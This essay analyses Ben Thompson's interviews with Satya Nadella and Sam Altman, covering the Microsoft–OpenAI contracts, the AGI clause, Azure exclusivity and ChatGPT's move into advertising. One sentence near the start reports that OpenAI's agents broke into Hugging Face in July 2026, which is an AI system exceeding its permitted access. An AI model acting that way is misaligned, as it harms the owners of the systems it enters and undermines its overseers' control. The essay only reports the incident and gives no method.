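# Ben Thompson's interviews with Satya Nadella and Sam Altman on OpenAI

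## The interviews and the ideas Thompson brought to them

Ben Thompson writes Stratechery, a subscription newsletter about the business strategy of technology companies. He once worked at Microsoft, and for many years he ran the newsletter by himself from Taiwan. John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, called it the newsletter "that everyone in tech reads" in *An Interview with Ben Thompson by John Collison*. Collison is Thompson's friend, and Stripe now sponsors Thompson, so Collison is not a neutral judge. Still, few newsletter writers regularly interview the chief executives of both Microsoft and OpenAI.

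Satya Nadella has run Microsoft since 2014. He joined in the early 1990s from Sun Microsystems, and he often explains the present to Thompson by referring to Microsoft in those years. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. At 19 he started the company Loopt, which lasted seven years. Thompson told Altman that its sale was an acquihire, meaning that the buyer mostly wanted the staff. After Loopt, Altman took over Y Combinator, the startup investor that had backed him.

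OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Altman says it had no product then and no plan for one. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm and took money from Microsoft, which also supplied computing power. Microsoft is now a major shareholder, holds a license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and sells AI products that compete with OpenAI's.

### Nine interviews

Thompson has interviewed Nadella five times and Altman four times, never together. Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies* dates the first three Nadella interviews, all before ChatGPT, to May 2019, April 2020 and October 2022. Nadella was alone for the first, but NBA commissioner Adam Silver joined him for the second and Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg for the third. The other six interviews took place as AI became the main business question for Microsoft and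 OpenAI.

| Date | Interviewed | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Altman and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer | Launch of the new Bing, Microsoft's search engine with an OpenAI model added |
| May 2024 | Nadella, with Scott in a separate interview | A Windows hardware event and Build, Microsoft's developer conference |
| March 2025 | Altman | No particular launch |
| October 2025 | Altman | DevDay, OpenAI's developer conference |
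| April 2026 | Altman and Matt Garman, chief executive of Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Launch of Bedrock Managed Agents, a joint product for running AI agents on Amazon's cloud |
| June 2026 | Nadella | Build |

The June 2026 interview seems to be the most recent with Nadella or Altman. Neither man appears in Stratechery's running list, *Interviews*, from early September to mid-November 2026, or in the newer entries beside Thompson's posts in *AI*, which run to December 3, when Garman returned alone. Thompson's AI posts from July 13 to August 11 include no interview with them either.

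Altman's latest interview took place three months before OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026, so it could not cover the break-in. Thompson (2026) discussed it with Brockman that September in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, and the two debated whether the company had taken security seriously beforehand.

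### The format and its limits

Thompson publishes each conversation as a lightly edited transcript and as a podcast. He normally sells his work by subscription, but he made both 2025 Altman interviews free to read, treating OpenAI as if it were a listed company. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, from March 2025, he explained that Altman "is of much higher interest than me" and should not be why anyone subscribes.

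Thompson also wrote that, because it was his interview, he had kept to "very traditional Stratechery points of interest." One was Altman's background and motives and their bearing on OpenAI. The other was whether OpenAI is a consumer technology company and what that should mean for its tactics. He brought up safety mainly as one of the motives that people had attributed to OpenAI over the years.

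Thompson had time for biography in that March conversation, but not in others. *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman*, from the Bing launch, explains that he had only a short time with two executives from two companies, so he skipped his usual questions about their lives and asked how the partnership had come about and how it worked. In October 2025 he had about 40 minutes with Altman, and he opened by saying that reading out OpenAI's deals and announcements from the previous month might use up all of it. Stratechery's *It's OpenAI's World, We're Just Living in It* says the interview contained about ten thoughts that could each have filled an hour, which shows how little Thompson could follow up.

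Product launches determined when the interviews took place. In April 2026, Thompson recorded an interview with Altman and Garman on a Friday, under an embargo, and asked how an OpenAI product on Amazon's cloud squared with the contract that gave Microsoft's cloud, Azure, exclusive access to OpenAI's models. On Sunday he heard that Microsoft was about to announce something and, he told Stratechery readers, wondered whether it might be a lawsuit. On Monday the two companies announced an amended contract that let OpenAI sell through any cloud provider. The interview came out on Tuesday, by which time his question, though a good one, was out of date.

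Even in launch-week interviews, Altman pleasantly declines to answer some questions. When Thompson asked in October 2025 which big technology company had stumbled after ChatGPT appeared, and suggested Meta, Altman said he did not want to name specific companies. When Thompson asked whether OpenAI was still building its own chip, Altman asked for a few months, after which he said it would "all make sense."

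Thompson sometimes dropped a subject before his guest had to respond. In March 2025 he raised the turmoil at OpenAI and its possible effect on relations with Microsoft, then added that he knew Altman had only good things to say about Microsoft, "so I'm not going to press you on it." He asked instead whether trouble had been inevitable, given that nobody in 2019 had imagined something like ChatGPT, which put both companies in front of the same users. Altman agreed that no one had expected OpenAI to become a giant consumer company. Thompson had himself supplied this explanation, which blames nobody, though it may well be right.

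Thompson often arrives with a theory, lays it out at some length and asks whether it is fair. This gets executives to discuss strategy in a depth that a news reporter's questions rarely reach, but their agreement is weak evidence when the theory flatters them. In April 2026, for example, Thompson argued that most of the value in AI would collect where a model meets its harness, the surrounding software that gives it tools, memory and permissions. OpenAI makes both, and when Thompson remarked that the thesis suited Altman's interest, Altman replied, "It is to my interest, I do agree."

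Midway through Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, Thompson told Altman that OpenAI's many deals were beginning to look coherent to him, and that this scared him a little because it might be confirmation bias. At nearly the same point, he said he had probably been wrong to complain about OpenAI selling its models to developers while it was short of computing capacity. He may have been responding to new information or been charmed by his guest, and he did not seem sure which.

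Thompson's financial ties are a smaller concern. In *Presented by Stripe*, Thompson (2026) restated his rules that nobody pays him for a post, he holds no individual stocks and he covers his own expenses. He took on Stripe as his exclusive sponsor in October 2026, after all nine interviews. In the same announcement, he conceded that he had never been truly objective about Stripe, because his business runs on its software and its founders are his friends. He had handled this by writing about the company less. His past at Microsoft is a similar but weaker tie, and he mentions it freely. In May 2024, he told Nadella that he had been at the first Build and that it was "a very dysfunctional event."

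The interviews are most useful when compared with each other. Thompson has interviewed the same men repeatedly, so he can ask them about their earlier statements. In May 2024, Nadella compared the OpenAI partnership to Microsoft's old partnership with Intel, and in June 2026 Thompson reminded him of the comparison and asked how he saw things now. The transcripts are less dependable for plain facts. After the June interview, Thompson added a note about a misunderstanding near its end over whether Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could run on models from companies other than Anthropic. He had looked for documentation that it could and found none.

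### Thompson's vocabulary

Many of the questions turn on a few words that Thompson uses in a narrow sense.

A platform, such as Windows, is a product on which other companies build their own products and businesses. In June 2026 Nadella recalled how Microsoft could release successive versions of Windows while Adobe and Autodesk, two makers of design software, kept building on it. A platform and the companies that build on it depend on each other. Adobe needs Windows to reach customers, and Windows is worth less to customers without Adobe's software. Scott had told Thompson in February 2023 that Microsoft had seen itself as a platform company since the first personal computers, and that it and OpenAI were building a platform of computing power and models for others to use.

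In Thompson's theory, an Aggregator gets its power from users. So many people go to it directly, out of habit or preference, that suppliers have to come to it and accept its terms. Thompson and Altman both used Google as an example in October 2025. Thompson said that an employer can make Bing the default on every office computer and everyone will still go to google.com. Websites that want those visitors have to suit Google. In April 2026, Thompson asked in *AI* whether the theory could survive a shortage of computing power, and answered that it could, insofar as "controlling demand will give power over supply."

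One company can be both an Aggregator and a platform. Thompson wrote in November 2026 that AI could make Roblox, the online game service, both, and he had already suggested something close to this for OpenAI with the phrase "the Windows of AI." People and businesses would reach AI through OpenAI's products, and the chip and data center industries would build for OpenAI as their customer, much as computer makers and processor companies once built for Windows. Stratechery's *OpenAI* page summarizes the position as one that "controls both hardware supplier and software developers."

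Altman did not accept the comparison to Windows. He said he always gets caught up on the differences in historical analogies, then offered his favorite, the transistor, because he expects AI to spread into every product as the transistor did. The choice of analogy matters because Windows made one company very powerful, while the transistor ended up in everyone's products without putting any single company in charge of them.

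Integration means that one company makes the connected parts of a product, while modularization means that several companies divide the work. The personal computer was modular, with Microsoft writing the operating system, Intel making the processors, and firms such as Dell and HP assembling the machines. In a May 2024 interview with Stratechery, Nadella called this the Gates/Grove model, after Bill Gates of Microsoft and Andy Grove of Intel. He contrasted it with Apple, which makes the whole device, and perhaps the newer Google, which trains its AI models on chips of its own design. He thought both approaches could work but leaned toward specialization. Full integration "works beautifully until one layer of yours is not competitive," he said, citing Microsoft's history as proof.

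In 2024 Nadella had preferred to let each company perfect its own layer, but by June 2026 he sounded less sure. He told Thompson that a company should not build AI chips unless it also builds a model, because in the long run the efficient way is to design chips, network and model together. That is an argument for integration, though Microsoft was already making chips in 2024, so he had not reversed his position.

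Thompson told Altman and Scott in February 2023 that a new product usually needs deep integration that only a single company can manage, and that partnerships come later, once everyone understands how the parts fit. Microsoft and OpenAI had instead started with a partnership. Altman said he had once had a "fantasy" of training a model, handing it off and never thinking about it again. In practice each company needed the other at every step, from early decisions about how the model should behave to the data that came back from users. Their partnership fits Thompson's rule better than it might seem to, because the two companies were straining to work as one.

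Commoditization happens when rival products become interchangeable, so no seller can charge much more than the others. Thompson used cloud computing as his example in April 2026. Altman remembered startups renting space in data centers and assembling their own servers before the cloud arrived. Then Amazon's AWS let anyone with a credit card rent capacity by the hour, and computing became, in Thompson's words, "fungible, elastic, cheap." The servers were now interchangeable, but customers could not replace Amazon with a rival at first because for a while no other company rented servers this way. When one part of a product becomes a commodity, the profit tends to move to a neighboring part that is still scarce.

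Microsoft and OpenAI therefore have conflicting interests in whether AI models become commodities. Similar models benefit a company that rents out the computing power to run them but hurt a company that sells models. In May 2024 Nadella described a market with many models and said that Microsoft's Copilot assistant would mix OpenAI's GPT-4o with others, including Microsoft's own small model, Phi. Thompson replied that this meant models would be commoditized, and asked why competition among the cloud companies would then differ from the previous 12 or 15 years. Nadella agreed, but thought the largest cloud companies still had a structural advantage. He did not expect a single winner among them. In servers, he said, operating systems, databases and web servers had each ended up with two or three suppliers, and the cloud had room for about as many.

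## How Microsoft and OpenAI depended on each other

Nadella welcomed interchangeable models in May 2024, but they would help Microsoft only if it could switch between them, and at the time it relied heavily on OpenAI. It had turned to OpenAI because it was behind in AI. Kevin Scott told Stratechery that same week that Microsoft used to spend plenty on AI but spread the money over too many projects. By 2019 he had a fairly clear idea of how models would improve as they grew. He saw two or three ways for Microsoft to catch up, and he and Nadella thought a deal with OpenAI would be the fastest.

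OpenAI lacked computers and the money to pay for them. When OpenAI (2019) announced Microsoft's first $1 billion, it explained that building a product was the obvious way to cover its costs but "would mean changing our focus." It planned to license some of its technology instead, with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling it. In February 2023 Thompson suggested that OpenAI was happy to give away the near-term gains in exchange for resources. Altman disliked the phrase "giving away" and said that OpenAI got more computers in return, as well as data from users of Microsoft's products.

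### Trust before contracts

The two companies had signed a new agreement a few weeks before that conversation, and Thompson asked how the partnership had changed. Altman said that the companies' dependence on each other was "a little bit scary" and that "no contract in the world can protect you for that." He had chosen Microsoft because he trusted Scott and Nadella, and he gave Scott 75 to 80 percent of the credit for the partnership's success. He later added that nobody ever gets the agreement right, and that only partners who trust each other eventually work it out.

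Some warmth was to be expected, since it was launch week and Scott was on the call. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026), the companies have also rewritten their contract at least three times since the start of 2025. But Altman never said the 2023 terms would last, and he predicted roughly what happened.

Thompson asked Scott whether Microsoft now depended completely on a separate company for what was arguably its most important technology. Scott said Microsoft still did a lot of its own AI research, some of it more advanced than ever because it started from OpenAI's work. He also said it made little sense to spread scarce researchers, computing power and data across competing projects, so Microsoft had stopped some internal work and sped up other work. Stopping those projects was sensible management, but it also made OpenAI harder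 to replace.

The risk became obvious in November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly fired Altman. Six months later, Thompson asked Scott, a major proponent of the deal, how stressful that had been. "It was stressful," Scott said, then talked about how well Microsoft had always worked with partners. Thompson asked whether he slept better knowing that Office could run on any model if it had to. Instead of agreeing, Scott said that a company building modern AI applications needed access to a frontier model, and that OpenAI was doing a brilliant job of making them.

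### The Intel comparison

In May 2024 Thompson asked Nadella about customers who worried that Microsoft relied on OpenAI, which it did not control. Nadella said OpenAI was a partner like Intel, or like the business-software company SAP when Microsoft was building its SQL Server database. Microsoft provided the infrastructure, OpenAI built the models, and both made applications. He said such a partnership stays stable if both sides keep winning. Microsoft had already gained new Azure customers, such as Shopify and Spotify, which came for OpenAI's models.

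The comparison to Microsoft and Intel was reasonable as a description of who built what, but it was a stretch commercially. Intel sold processors and left the operating system and the word processor to Microsoft, while OpenAI's ChatGPT competed for the same users as Microsoft's Copilot. Microsoft had also invested in OpenAI and had rights to its technology, so the two companies were tied much more closely than Microsoft and Intel had been.

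In a June 2026 Stratechery interview, Nadella still called OpenAI a premier partner. But when Thompson brought up Intel again, Nadella pointed to Microsoft's partnership with SAP. He said both companies had done well out of it and Microsoft "then went on to do other things."

### Five sets of terms

The companies' announcements show how the formal ties loosened.

| Date | Where OpenAI could run | Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology | Revenue share | Microsoft's investment |
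|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Azure only | Preferred partner for selling some "pre-AGI" technology | Not announced | $1 billion |
| January 2023 | Azure only, for research, products and API | Use of the models across Microsoft's products | Not announced | "Multibillion dollar" |
| January 2025 | API on Azure only; Microsoft had first refusal on new capacity | Use in Microsoft's products, through 2030 | Both ways, through 2030 | Major investor |
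| October 2025 | API on Azure only, until AGI; ChatGPT and other non-API products anywhere | Models and products through 2032, including after AGI | Until a panel verified AGI | About 27 percent, valued at about $135 billion |
| April 2026 | Any cloud, with new products first on Azure | The same through 2032, but no longer exclusive | OpenAI pays through 2030, up to a cap; Microsoft pays nothing | Major shareholder |

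The API lets other companies' software call OpenAI's models. It mattered most to Azure because developers who wanted those models in an application had to get them from Microsoft's cloud, either directly or through OpenAI. Microsoft (2023) had made Azure OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider for all its work. Two years later, as OpenAI launched its Stargate data center project, Microsoft (2025) replaced its exclusivity on new capacity with a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the work before going elsewhere.

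Thompson said this ended the part of the partnership that mattered. His podcast co-host Andrew Sharp summarized the argument that week, saying that the two companies' goals and expectations were now misaligned and that each had chosen a rational direction.

In October 2025, when OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal. Microsoft (2025) announced that, in return, OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft could also pursue AGI alone or with other partners, subject to a limit on computing power if it used OpenAI's technology.

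The API stayed on Azure, and Nadella interpreted this strictly. In November 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, that if OpenAI and another company trained a model together, they would have to run it on Azure, with a few exceptions such as the US government. In February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, the two companies said jointly on Microsoft's blog that the October terms still held. But by April Altman was about to launch an agent product with Amazon, and he told Thompson he felt "very good" about where its limits lay. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, pointed out that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's clouds before that month's amendment, which gave it Microsoft's official permission.

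### Nadella's largest customer

OpenAI was also a Microsoft customer, and by 2024 a worryingly large one. In the second half of that year, Microsoft gave up some data center sites it had planned to lease, and rivals took them. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis and joined Dwarkesh Patel for the November 2025 interview, had expected Microsoft to have 12 to 13 gigawatts of capacity by 2028. After the pause in leasing, he expected about 9.5.

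Nadella told Patel that Microsoft "didn't want to just be a hoster for one company." He argued that a customer that large will eventually build its own data centers, which creates a problem for the company hosting it. He also said that European rules would not let Microsoft serve European customers from Texas, and that Nvidia was releasing new chips so quickly that a huge purchase in any one year would leave Microsoft with four or five years of depreciation on a single generation.

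By June 2026 Nadella's rule was to divide Microsoft's computing capacity among Azure's customers, its own applications, and research. He did not want to "allocate all my compute only to one player." Thompson asked whether he had underinvested. "Not really," Nadella said, but he also said that Microsoft was short of capacity and was turning away young AI labs that wanted to rent chips. Seven months earlier, Dylan Patel had objected that Microsoft could have built the extra capacity and used it for Azure, Office and GitHub without giving any of it to OpenAI. Nadella replied that he wanted to build in other places and at other times. That explains why Microsoft paused building better than it explains why the company was short of capacity.

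The shortage hurts Azure's customers. In January 2026 Azure narrowly missed expectations after Microsoft gave more capacity to its own research and applications. Thompson imagined a customer concluding, "I'm competing against my supplier." Nadella answered that he would rather refuse the easy money from AI labs than disappoint companies that had trusted Azure for years.

The policy had not made Microsoft's AI sales much less dependent on OpenAI either. According to Newsquawk's *Microsoft (MSFT) says AI sales mostly come from OpenAI, according to disclosures*, OpenAI accounted for $24.1 billion of those sales in the 2026 fiscal year, or about 70 percent. Thompson had worried in 2023 that Microsoft depended on OpenAI's models, and three years later it also depended on OpenAI as a customer.

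### Microsoft's own models

Microsoft had meanwhile started to rebuild what it had cut by developing its own models, called MAI. In November 2025, Dwarkesh Patel asked Nadella about an MAI text model that ranked only 36th on a public leaderboard. Nadella replied that it was a small model, trained on about 15,000 Nvidia chips, and that he did not want to use computing power to duplicate what OpenAI's models could already do. Microsoft released seven MAI models at Build in June 2026.

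Nadella plans to let each company train an MAI model further on its own data and tests, so that what the model learns stays with that company. Thompson asked whether customization that deep was possible only with MAI models, and Nadella said it was, so a Microsoft customer who wants it cannot switch to OpenAI's models.

Microsoft's new models still depend partly on OpenAI's. Microsoft stressed that it had built them from scratch, without distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). But Nadella told Thompson that at the very end Microsoft did use a form of distillation from OpenAI's models, to which it has full rights, and that some of the performance gains came from this. When Thompson pointed out that the time for this was limited, Nadella replied, "There's five years of it."

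Thompson also asked whether Microsoft had been "a little bit lulled to sleep" by handing so much over to OpenAI. Nadella replied that there was a lot more competition now, from Google and from companies he would not have heard of in 2018. That is a fair defense of the 2019 deal, but it does not explain why Microsoft waited so long to build a serious alternative. One reason may be that Microsoft was not free to pursue AGI on its own until the October 2025 contract.

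### Was Azure's exclusivity hurting Microsoft?

In his introduction to the April 2026 interview in Stratechery, Thompson argued that Microsoft was right to give up its exclusive hold on OpenAI's API. Many enterprises care first about getting models on the cloud they already use, so as long as Azure was the only big cloud with OpenAI's models, companies on Amazon's cloud had a reason to buy from Anthropic. That hurt OpenAI, and therefore Microsoft, which owns a large part of it. Anthropic was growing so fast, he thought, that the damage to Microsoft's stake had come to outweigh the advantage to Azure.

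Microsoft owned about 27 percent of OpenAI at the end of March 2026, according to a commentary on Microsoft's quarterly filing reposted on Bubbles. By then it had paid in $11.8 billion of the $13 billion it had promised. Parameter (2026) put the stake at 26.79 percent, worth about $228 billion at OpenAI's latest valuation of $852 billion.

There is decent evidence that customers wanted OpenAI's models on Amazon's cloud. Thompson suggested to Altman and Garman what he called a cynical view of their new product, that each wanted access to the other's customers, and both agreed that this was part of it. But Garman also said that companies on Amazon's cloud were already calling OpenAI's models directly, and that startups commonly did so. Nadella had told Thompson in 2024 that he had yet to meet an enterprise customer with only one cloud. Exclusivity probably lost OpenAI the cautious buyers who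 wanted the model inside their existing security controls and contracts, rather than everyone on Amazon.

It is harder to say how many of those buyers went to Anthropic because of Azure. In June 2026 Nadella credited Anthropic's rise in coding to a better approach, saying it "showed up with a model" that could work through a task as an agent. A company that bought Claude because it was better at programming might have done so regardless of Azure.

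The last step, that the harm to the stake outweighed Azure's gain, holds only if OpenAI lost more than about $3.70 in value for every dollar Azure gained. Microsoft keeps all of Azure's gain but bears only about 27 percent of OpenAI's loss, so the break-even point is 1 ÷ 0.27, or about 3.7.

Thompson did not estimate how much Azure gained from exclusivity, so the gains used here are invented. If exclusivity was worth $10 billion to Microsoft's cloud over its lifetime, after costs, it was a bad bargain if it reduced OpenAI's value by more than $37 billion, a little over 4 percent of $852 billion. If it was worth $50 billion, the break-even loss rises to about $185 billion, more than a fifth of the company. Thompson's conclusion is easy to believe if the gain was $10 billion, but much harder to believe if it was $50 billion.

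OpenAI also pays Microsoft a share of its revenue, up to a cap. Until the payments reach that cap, Microsoft loses some revenue whenever OpenAI loses a sale, so the break-even is below $3.70. OpenAI's recent funding rounds raised the break-even by diluting Microsoft's stake, which weakened the case for sacrificing Azure to help OpenAI. Without those rounds, Microsoft's stake would have been 32.5 percent and the break-even about $3.08.

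In return for giving up exclusivity, Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue (Microsoft, 2026), which Thompson expected to console Azure's managers. The bargain could be good for Microsoft even if Thompson's argument about the stake is wrong. In June, he asked Nadella how long he had been torn over it between his roles as operator and investor. Nadella said that Microsoft was an operating company and that "investment is just more of an accident."

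### The AGI clause

Microsoft also got rid of the risk that an AGI declaration would end its license. From the beginning, the license had covered only technology that came before AGI, though nobody knew how to recognize AGI. OpenAI's board had the power to decide when AGI had arrived, and that decision would end Microsoft's licenses and other commercial terms, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* (2025). OpenAI therefore stood to gain from declaring AGI early, while Microsoft would benefit from a delay.

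OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." The 2019 announcement described a system that could master more fields than any one person, each at the level of a world expert, combining the skills of Curie, Turing and Bach. Neither definition was precise enough to be much use in a contract. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) recounts a December 2024 report by The Information that the companies had agreed on a test in 2023. Under that test, OpenAI would have AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This threshold was easier to measure, though it tracked commercial success more than intelligence.

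Under the October 2025 contract, OpenAI could no longer decide on its own that it had reached AGI. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration, although Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that it was unclear how the panel would work or what definition of AGI it would use. Less also depended on the panel's finding, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 either way. A finding of AGI would still end the revenue share, reportedly about 20 percent, along with Azure's API exclusivity and Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods.

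In April 2026 the companies made OpenAI's payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and ended API exclusivity. Willison concluded that the clause was dead, and Thompson agreed, writing that the agreement would now run through 2032 "no matter what." But most of that protection dated from October, and the revenue share ends in 2030. Microsoft's announcement did not mention the research methods, so the panel may still have a small role.

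Altman had done little to clarify what AGI meant. In February 2023, Thompson asked him how he defined it and how he would know that OpenAI was getting there. Altman said that OpenAI cared a lot about AGI and "that's going well," then talked about Microsoft. In 2025 he told Thompson that the term had become devalued, and Thompson proposed his own test, which was whether a coding agent could work autonomously.

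By late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so they pass Thompson's test on well-specified work. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance on most economically valuable work, so being good at programming isn't enough. Under the old contract, Microsoft's license could have depended on which definition of AGI applied.

Scott's forecast of May 2024 was much easier to check. He expected a computer, probably with human help, to prove the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers before a mathematician did. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Claude, which the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

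## OpenAI as a consumer company: products, advertising and computing costs

Soon after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Thompson began calling OpenAI "the accidental consumer tech company." He argued that the research lab had come upon one of the rarest opportunities in technology, but that its staff hadn't joined to build consumer products, which they could have done at Facebook. He thought this explained a lot of OpenAI's internal tension, including some well-known departures.

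Altman mostly agreed in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About Building a Consumer Tech Company* (March 2025). He had wanted to run a lab that worked out how to make AGI. He knew from coaching founders at Y Combinator that running a big consumer company completely takes over a chief executive's life, though he added that he had the best job in tech and that nobody would feel sorry for him.

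### How ChatGPT came about

Before ChatGPT, OpenAI sold access to its GPT-3 model through an API. Altman said copywriting was the only kind of business built on it that had really worked. But developers kept chatting with the models in the Playground, a page OpenAI had made for testing them, which suggested a chat product.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in about August 2022 and planned to release a chatbot built on it. By then the staff were used to GPT-4, and most of them thought a chatbot running on the older GPT-3.5 would flop. Altman and a few others thought that releasing GPT-4 and a chat window together would feel to the public like a machine passing the Turing test, so he wanted to release them separately. OpenAI released the chat window first, with GPT-3.5, as a "research preview." Colleagues were about to name it "Chat with GPT 3.5" when Altman returned from vacation, said "absolutely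 not" and settled on ChatGPT within a day or so.

Traffic broke OpenAI's servers every day and dropped every night, when people at the company would say the craze was over. Each day's peak was higher than the last. By the fifth day Altman was sure traffic would keep growing, because he had seen the same pattern at startups such as Airbnb and Dropbox. He thinks the weaker model helped, because slightly lower demand gave OpenAI time to turn itself into a company.

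ChatGPT's scale was more "accidental" than the product itself. Altman said OpenAI had discussed building a chatbot before it had an API, and had waited only because the models weren't good enough. He told Stratechery in October 2025 that OpenAI wrote down a strategy after ChatGPT's early success and that the next two and a half years had gone almost exactly to plan.

### A billion users or the best model

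In March 2025 Thompson asked Altman which would be worth more in five years, a site with a billion daily users that never has to advertise for customers or the state-of-the-art model. "The 1-billion user site I think," Altman said. He expected most models to become commodities quickly, "except the very, very leading edge." He saw lasting value in a giant internet company, the cheapest possible supply of computing for running models, and the best research.

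The five years are not up, but 2026 has cast some doubt on Altman's answer. OpenAI had more than a billion weekly users in August, but its revenue has stopped growing. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) attributes this at least partly to the poor reception of its newest model. Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses, went public in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), far above the $852 billion at which investors had valued OpenAI earlier in the year. A large audience is worth less than Altman suggested if the customers who spend the most will leave for a better model.

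Thompson worried that OpenAI was trying to be both a platform and what he calls an Aggregator. If OpenAI had an opportunity on Facebook's scale, he asked, why was it spending effort on an API for developers, including old versions it had to maintain? He said Facebook had also tried to be both, until smartphones forced it to stop being a platform and become a feed of content with ads, which proved a much better business.

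Altman replied that OpenAI's platform would be more like signing in to other websites with a Google account than like an operating system. OpenAI would sell three or four products as big as ChatGPT as one subscription, and people could choose to use their OpenAI account with other companies' services, bringing their credits and an AI that remembered them. This answers part of the objection, because other companies would keep their own products. But OpenAI would keep the user's history and preferences, which are what bring people back, so the plan is closer to Aggregation than the word "platform" suggests. Altman didn't really dispute that OpenAI might take on too much. He said it turned down almost everything and still had to do many things at once.

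Thompson partly withdrew his complaint about the API in October 2025 because he expected OpenAI's shortage of computing capacity to pass, just as slow processors get faster. The shortage had not passed by April 2026, when Altman told Stratechery that far more customers were asking for extra capacity at any price than were arguing about the price. Thompson's original complaint may therefore have been stronger than he came to think.

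The same October interview covered apps in ChatGPT, which let people use services such as the property site Zillow without leaving the chat. Apps were OpenAI's third attempt at this. Altman said that the first, plugins, had failed, and that the second, custom versions of ChatGPT called GPTs, had been used mostly inside companies. Thompson asked whether OpenAI now had enough users to dictate terms to a company like Zillow. Altman said OpenAI could have taken the listings and displayed them itself, which might have been slightly easier for users but terrible for Zillow. Instead, Zillow controls what appears on the screen, and users link their Zillow accounts. An Aggregator could change those terms once its suppliers had no alternative, and Thompson did not ask what would stop OpenAI from doing so.

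### The case for advertising

Thompson told Altman in March 2025 that serving billions of people meant advertising, and that OpenAI was already late. He had several reasons.

Thompson argued that most people will not pay for software that makes them more productive, even when it is obviously worth the price. Those who will pay also try every rival, so OpenAI would have to keep winning them back. Advertising would let it earn money from everyone else, and would also increase revenue per user without raising prices, because advertisers would pay.

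Thompson said Google's search ads work so well because users tell Google what they are looking for. People tell ChatGPT much more, so even "the dumbest advertising ever" would be extremely well targeted. OpenAI also had no existing business model to undercut.

The last premise is the weakest, because OpenAI did have a business to protect. It sold subscriptions, and a better free product gives people less reason to subscribe. The first premise also weakened. By October Thompson was asking whether people were more willing to pay than he had assumed, and he agreed when Altman said ChatGPT had shown they were. Thompson's points about reach and intent held up better. In March, for example, Altman conceded that the Chinese company DeepSeek had gone viral partly because it gave everyone a kind of reasoning model that OpenAI had kept for paying customers. He had decided to put more in the free tier,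 which OpenAI would have to fund somehow.

Altman's first response to the case for advertising was "I hope not." He said he wasn't dogmatic about it, but he didn't like ads that much, OpenAI had a great subscription business, and he would rather charge a lot for an automated software engineer than make "some number of dimes" from ads. He was more interested in commerce. If someone bought a product they had found through Deep Research, OpenAI's research tool, the company might take a fee of about 2 percent, but he said it would never accept money to change what the tool recommended.

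In October Altman gave a stronger reason for caution about ads. People trust ChatGPT even when it gets things wrong, he said, because they believe it is trying to help them, and that trust "would fall precipitously" if OpenAI gave anything less than its best answer. As a way around this, Thompson suggested that when ten retailers sell the same product, ChatGPT could favor those that let users buy inside the chat and pay OpenAI a cut. That would still be a mild form of payment for placement. Altman did not say whether he would do it. Instead he returned to Thompson's earlier remark about Instagram and said its ads had made him think "maybe ads don't always suck," because he had bought things he would never have found otherwise. He still had no advertising model in mind, but he no longer objected to the idea.

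### Ads, Instant Checkout and Sora

OpenAI launched ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, eleven months after Altman said "I hope not." The price of a thousand ad views fell from $60 to $25 within weeks, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses*. Still, by the end of August the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, as OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Days earlier, advertising agencies had been complaining on LinkedIn that the ads weren't performing, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026).

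The number of advertisers on ChatGPT rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October, when ads were running in 83 countries, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. In early December, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said annualized ad revenue had reached $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The $2 billion figure is a safer guide because the higher one assumes that a shopping peak lasts all year.

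A rough calculation shows how far advertising has to go to match subscriptions. Suppose that 5 percent of ChatGPT's billion weekly users pay $20 a month, or $240 a year. The 5 percent and the $20 are assumptions, used here to keep the sums simple. Those 50 million subscribers would bring in $12 billion a year. To match that, OpenAI would have to earn this much from each of the 950 million people who don't pay:

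$12 billion ÷ 950 million ≈ $12.63 a year

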